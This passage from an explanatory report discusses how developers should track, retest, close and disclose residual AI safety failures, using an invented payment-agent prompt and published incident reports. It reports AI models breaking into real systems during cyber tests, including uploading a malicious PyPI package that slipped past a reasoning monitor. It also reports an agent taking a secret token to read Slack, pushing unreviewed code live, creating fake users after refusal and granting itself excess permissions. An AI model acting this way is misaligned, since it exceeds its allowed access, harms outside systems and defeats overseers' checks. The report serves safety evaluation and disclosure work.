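| Closing rule | No failures in 300 new runs after a repair, with the approval step off, plus no failures in ten runs of each of ten new rewordings. Someone outside the repair team closes the record. |

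The record gives the results with and without the control and counts payments separately from failed runs, so the finance team can see how much the control helped and how many payments it missed. If several prompts fail for the same reason, one record can cover them all as long as it lists each prompt's results. CMS likewise uses one record for duplicate weaknesses.

The cause is only "suspected" because the evidence is weak. If the word "urgent" made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as five failures against one about 14% of the time. Stronger evidence may not settle the question either, as Anthropic found when it investigated incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In these incidents, which were separate from the one in AISI's own tests, the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration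 had left them connected.

In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was a simulation. It later reran the models from different points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that its own claims about what they believed had been too strong given that they were based on what the models wrote. An exception record should therefore date each explanation and keep old explanations when new ones replace them.

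### Checking that other controls would catch the failure

Developers often defend a residual failure by pointing to another layer of protection, but that defence needs to be tested. Anthropic checked several of its other controls against the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

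Another set of monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's reasoning included the mistaken belief that its environment was simulated, and the monitor missed the attack because it accepted this.

The office agent could have a similar problem. Suppose the developer replaced the software approval step with a monitoring model that misses 5% of unapproved payments overall. If the monitor's misses were independent of the agent's failures, an unapproved payment would get through in about 2.5% of runs of P-087. But if the monitor also treated "urgent" as permission, that could rise to nearly 50%. A software rule that holds every payment is easier to rely on because it gives the same result each time, whatever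 the email contains.

### When to close a record

If P-087 still fails half the time, it has a 50% chance of passing a single rerun but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. Ten clean reruns are still not conclusive, because five failures in ten runs don't establish that the true failure probability is 50%. The 95% interval for that probability runs from 19% to 81%, and an unrepaired prompt that fails 19% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing ten reruns.

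| Clean reruns in a row | Chance if the prompt still fails 50% of the time | Chance if it still fails 19% of the time | Upper bound on its failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 81% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% | 26% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 300 | practically zero | practically zero | 1.0% |

Thirty clean reruns are enough to show that the repair had some effect, but a failure probability of 9.5% would still be plausible, so they don't show that the prompt is safe. The record's closing rule requires 300 clean reruns because the developer in this example has set a limit of 1% on unapproved payments for any single prompt.

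A strict rule will reject some good repairs, because a prompt with a true failure probability of only 0.1% has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. When that happens, the developer can leave the record open and accept the remaining risk, or do enough further runs to show that the failure rate is below the limit despite the failure. For a minor failure, such as an unnecessary email, 30 runs may be enough.

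Repeated attempts to close a record can also mislead. If engineers make five repairs that have no effect and test each with ten runs, a prompt that fails 19% of the time has nearly a 50% chance of getting through at least one of the five tests without a failure. The record should include every retest, even the unsuccessful ones, and the final test should use new runs.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking in most of the reruns. Judged by the original run alone, the model would have seemed much more likely to stop than it was.

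### Limits and acceptance in AI safety cases

AI developers have guidance on using test results to make a decision, although most of it concerns misuse. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The stated requirements provide something to measure tolerance against, and the final decision is close to acceptance. AISI also recommends that outside parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

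To turn this into a decision, a developer needs a number to compare with a limit. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces one way to get that number, a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version. In it, a hypothetical developer must show that its AI assistant doesn't increase expected harm by more than a threshold, $T$.

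The developer doesn't need to show that every attack fails. Red team members try to get past the safeguards on a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person takes to get useful answers. If the system would have banned an attacker's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that much time and how likely they would be to succeed.

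With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

1. Without the assistant, experts expect 0.020 large-scale attacks a year.
2. With an unprotected assistant, they expect 0.100.
3. With the safeguards, they expect 0.025.

The safeguards remove about 94% of the added risk, leaving an increase of 0.005 attacks a year, or one extra attack every 200 years. If the limit $T$ is 0.010, the system is within it, but someone must still have chosen $T$ and decided that such a risk is acceptable.

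Clymer and colleagues also have the red team keep looking for new attacks after release, and the developer must respond before the estimated risk exceeds $T$. In their example, the developer needs up to a month to respond, so it has to forecast the risk a month ahead. They describe the month as an arbitrary placeholder. Exception records could likewise state which result would reopen a closed record or end an acceptance early.

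The weakness of this approach is that the final number depends on expert judgements about how many people would attempt an attack and how hard they would try. The example also covers only attackers with little expertise and less than $30,000, so it can't be applied directly to an office agent that makes its own mistakes. But its layout would be useful for any system, because it divides the argument into separate claims, such as the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask for. A single failure on a kind of request missing from the tests could weaken that claim more than a dozen failures of a familiar kind. The exception record should therefore name the claim that each failure affects.

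The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats accepting a risk as a separate step. Signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to defining in advance how they will judge whether a large-scale risk is acceptable, and to going ahead only if it is. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, by the independent evaluator METR, illustrates what a developer's policy might look like, although it is based mainly on the third draft of the code. Decisions under the code concern whole categories of risk, such as cyberattacks, and records of individual failures would be part of the evidence for them.

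### OpenAI's descriptions of remaining failures

OpenAI comes closer to listing exceptions in its simulation of internal coding work. Serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, and OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases. All four were rated severity 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

In one case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script so that unreviewed code could go live. It also created fake test users directly in a database after being refused through the normal route, and it gave an automated helper broader permissions than the job needed, with approval of individual actions switched off.

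A customer can learn things from these descriptions that the 53% drop doesn't show, and could respond by keeping tokens out of the agent's reach or locking its deployment scripts. OpenAI also reports that flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. The Slack token case looks like a serious version of that problem, so it deserves more attention than the falling total suggests.

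The four descriptions still lack most of what an exception record needs. OpenAI presents them as examples and doesn't describe the other 30 of the 34 flags. It sampled each task once per model, so the results don't show whether Astra would take the token every time or once in 1,000 runs. It gives no owner, retest date or closing rule for any of the cases. It calls the overall prevalence very low but doesn't compare the 0.063% rate with a limit set beforehand.

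OpenAI may well have some of this information internally. If not, it could rerun each flagged task 20 times. That would take at most 680 runs, about 1% of the number it made with Astra for the simulation. A person could also read all 34 flagged transcripts in a few days and remove any false alarms.

OpenAI's dated change log is a good model for keeping such records up to date. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI recorded that it had renamed one of its measures, removed a chart that compared metrics and added examples from the models' reasoning. A reader who had relied on the chart can see when it was removed. But the log doesn't always keep the information it replaces. The 22 September entry about the health tests gives the reason for the correction but not the earlier scores, so readers need an old copy to find out how much changed. An exception record should keep both the original and corrected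 values.

### Checking that the list is complete

A list of exceptions can be accurate and still leave out the worst failure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed some. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in the missing transcripts.

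In September, Anthropic reported on a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible check, because a search that missed them would have been unreliable. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than others, since Anthropic already knew about them from earlier searches. A stronger check would be to hide artificial incidents among the transcripts. Finding all of 59 varied examples would support a catch rate of at least 95% for incidents like them.

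Developers can apply the same check to exception records. Before relying on a new judge or search, they can run it on the transcripts behind every open and closed record and see which transcripts it finds.

### Publishing exceptions without helping attackers

When a developer publishes individual exceptions instead of only a total, customers can protect themselves and other developers can look for the same problem. Outsiders can also question the severity ratings and spot categories the developer has overlooked.

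The danger of publishing a failure depends on what kind it is. A prompt that reliably gets instructions for a chemical weapon is useful to an attacker as soon as it is published. A description of an agent that grants too many permissions is much less useful, though not harmless. An attacker who read the full record for P-087 would learn to call a fraudulent invoice urgent.

For most records, a developer could publish everything except the prompt's text, the transcripts and any details of the cause that would help someone reproduce the failure. In the public version of P-087, the developer could say that the agent paid invoices without approval in five of ten runs with the instruction, and that a separate approval step stops these payments. Customers would then know to keep that step on. AISI suggests something similar for the wider case for a system's safeguards, where relevant third parties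 would get full details and the public version may be redacted.

Restricted disclosure works only if the outside party can see enough to disagree with the developer. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. Publishing it was reasonable because the attack depended on a misconfigured test and Anthropic had notified the affected parties.

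Outside researchers also need a safe way to report failures that the developer hasn't found. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), guidance on the risks of foundation models recommends that developers publish a clear policy for reporting safety problems and protect the researchers who follow it. The idea comes from software security, where a researcher typically reports a flaw privately and publishes the details after the company has had time to fix it. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this approach can work for AI safeguards.

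It is hard to tell when a failure is fixed, because the prompt may still occasionally cause the failure after a repair, and a reworded version may cause it as often as the original did. The same attack may also work on other companies' models. A fixed deadline for publishing the prompt could therefore expose systems that nobody has repaired. It would be safer to publish the summary promptly and withhold the prompt's text until the record meets its closing rule and other affected developers have had time to test their models. The outside party with full access should be able to challenge long delays, because otherwise a developer could keep an embarrassing failure secret by never closing its record.
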